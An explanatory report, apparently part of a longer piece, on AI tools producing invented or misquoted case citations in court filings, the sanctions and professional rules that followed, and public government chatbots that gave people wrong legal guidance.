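Court records show what happens when people fail to catch an AI tool's errors, but rarely what the tool did. In August 2026, lawyers defending the insurer State Farm admitted that AI had generated fake cases in their filings (LAist, *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit*, 2026). According to Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, seven nonexistent cases appeared across eight filings, alongside real decisions with the wrong names or with quotations they did not contain. Lawyers for the homeowner suing State Farm raised the problem at a court conference after they couldn't find the cases.

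The lawyer responsible had used Irys, a platform built for legal work. She said she had mistakenly believed that it was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and that it checked citations internally. According to Brinsa, Irys's current documentation describes a search of CourtListener, a free database of US court decisions, and a separate function for checking citations. Brinsa could not establish which of these functions were available to the lawyer or whether she used them.

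The invented cases suggest that at least part of the text came from the model's memory, because a search returns only documents that exist. But a model can also invent a case after a failed search, so the filings alone don't show whether the software searched. Either way, the lawyer misunderstood the software before making any mistake about the law. A product sold as "legal AI" may only write text, or it may also search case law, confirm that citations exist, or check whether decisions are still good law. Users need to know which of these it has done to know what they still have to check.

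*Farris* is just as hard to classify. A member of the lawyer's staff uploaded trial court documents to CoCounsel, which produced the first draft. The lawyer spent six hours adding to it in the same file, without properly verifying the authorities it cited. The judges first became suspicious because the file was still called "CoCounsel Skill Results". The mix of real cases and false quotations could have come from a tool that found the decisions and misreported them, or from a model that produced the names of real cases without any search.

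| Filing | Tool | Did it search case law? | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) | ChatGPT | No | Invented decisions |
| State Farm filings (2026) | Irys | Unclear | Invented decisions, wrong case names and false quotations |
| *Farris* (2026) | CoCounsel | Unclear | False quotations and misstated holdings, attributed to real authorities |

Courts could clear this up by asking what the AI tool searched and retrieved, but they have had little reason to. The Sixth Circuit ordered the lawyer to explain who wrote the briefs, whether AI was involved, how anyone had checked the citations, and whether the lawyer had used AI in the trial court. It did not ask about the tool's searches or results. The questions it did ask are enough to decide whether a lawyer was careless, but an operator trying to prevent the next error would also need the search log.

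Larger collections of cases have the same gap. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, published an analysis of 114 US cases in which a lawyer's filing contained errors that AI had caused or was suspected of causing. Most did not name the tool, and half of those that did involved some version of ChatGPT. Solo practices and small firms made up 90% of the law firms involved. That may partly reflect less access to expensive databases or to colleagues who could check the work, but most American law firms are small, so the figure doesn't show that their lawyers are more careless.

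The penalties vary widely:

- In the State Farm case, a judge ordered a lawyer to pay $999.99. According to Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations*, this was one cent below the amount that requires a notice to the State Bar of California.
- In an earlier case, a judge fined two law firms that were suing State Farm $31,000. Harrison Dupré, in *If You Can't Pay the Fine, Don't Do the Crime*, quotes the finding that apparently nobody at either firm had checked the research before filing it.
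- A federal judge in Massachusetts barred a lawyer from an insurance case and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's legal costs, as Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports.
- A court in Mississippi disqualified all four attorneys in a case, according to Embry (2026), in *A Pox On Everyone’s House*.

Clients can lose more than their lawyers do. In *Farris*, the court removed the lawyer, refused to pay for the work on the appeal, and referred the matter to its chief judge to consider discipline. It also ordered new briefs from a new lawyer, so Farris, who could not afford to hire one, had to wait longer for a decision on his sentence. Prosecutors also make AI-based errors. *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases* (Johnson, 2026) reports that a California appeals court decided to appoint a judge to investigate such errors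 in four prosecutions.

### What courts and professional bodies require

American lawyers are responsible for AI errors mostly under rules that are older than the technology. Most states have adopted a version of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct. Rule 1.1 requires competence, and a comment on it extends this to keeping up with relevant technology. Rule 5.3 requires lawyers to supervise the people who assist them. In 2024, the Association applied its rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. The bars of California, New York and Florida have also published guidance.

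The Sixth Circuit reads these duties strictly. A lawyer must examine every citation in a filing, whichever tool produced it, and can't leave that to staff who aren't lawyers. A similar rule gives Reason's *AI-Generated Briefing Must Be Cite-Checked by Lawyer, Not Just a Paralegal* (2026) its title. The lawyer in *Farris* got no credit for citing real cases, nor for using a product from a trusted company. On that last point the court cited the audit by Magesh and colleagues. It also listed other steps that may be relevant:

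- considering whether to tell clients about the use of AI or obtain their consent
- protecting confidential and privileged information
- adopting a policy for the whole firm
- billing ethically for work done with AI

Lawyers may also have to show how they checked their work. In *Whiting v. City of Athens* (2026), the Sixth Circuit held that it could ask who wrote a brief, whether generative AI was involved and how the writers had checked the citations. According to the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations*, the court decided that these questions did not breach the confidentiality of lawyers' work or their communications with clients. A firm that records who opened each source, and when, could easily answer such questions.

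By May 2024, more than 25 federal judges had issued orders that required lawyers to disclose their use of AI or limited its use in their courtrooms. Disclosure helps judges decide which filings to examine more closely, but it doesn't make the citations accurate.

These duties depend on lawyers being able to find out what their tools do. Magesh and colleagues object that bar associations tell lawyers to understand the technology's risks, while no legal AI company had published the evidence lawyers would need to do so. Without that evidence, it is hard for a firm to decide which tool to buy or where to concentrate its checking. A lawyer still has no excuse for skipping the check, since anyone can open *Washington* and read it.

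### When the reader is not a lawyer

None of these professional rules protects people who ask a public chatbot about their own case. No lawyer reviews the answer before they read it, and most people lack the skills for steps 2 to 4 of the check.

New York City's chatbot for business owners, launched in October 2023, drew on more than 2,000 of the city's own web pages. In March 2024 the news site The Markup reported that the chatbot had wrongly told landlords they didn't have to accept tenants with housing vouchers, and employers that they could take a share of their workers' tips. A business owner could have broken the law by following what looked like the city's own advice.

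Britain's Government Digital Service tested GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions from the pages of the government's website. It reported in January 2024 that nearly 70% of users in its pilot found the answers useful, but that accuracy fell short of the standard required for the site. Some users dismissed the risk of mistakes because they trusted the GOV.UK name. The pilot used a model that is now old, so these results don't show how accurate a current version would be. Users may well still trust the name, because that trust didn't depend on the model.

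Brinsa suggests that something similar happened in the State Farm case, where trust in Westlaw spread to a product that only resembled it. A warning to "check the sources" is a weak remedy, since people who believe the government or a legal database has already checked them have little reason to check again. It would probably help more to state exactly what the system has and hasn't checked, for example that it searched current city rules but not court decisions.

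Operators also have a legal reason to take on more of the checking. Magesh and colleagues note that a Canadian airline has been held liable for negligent misrepresentation over what its chatbot told a customer. For common questions, such as how soon a landlord must return a deposit, a public body could have a lawyer verify the answer once and recheck it whenever the law changes. It could send unusual questions to trained staff, who would see the draft answer and the retrieved sources.
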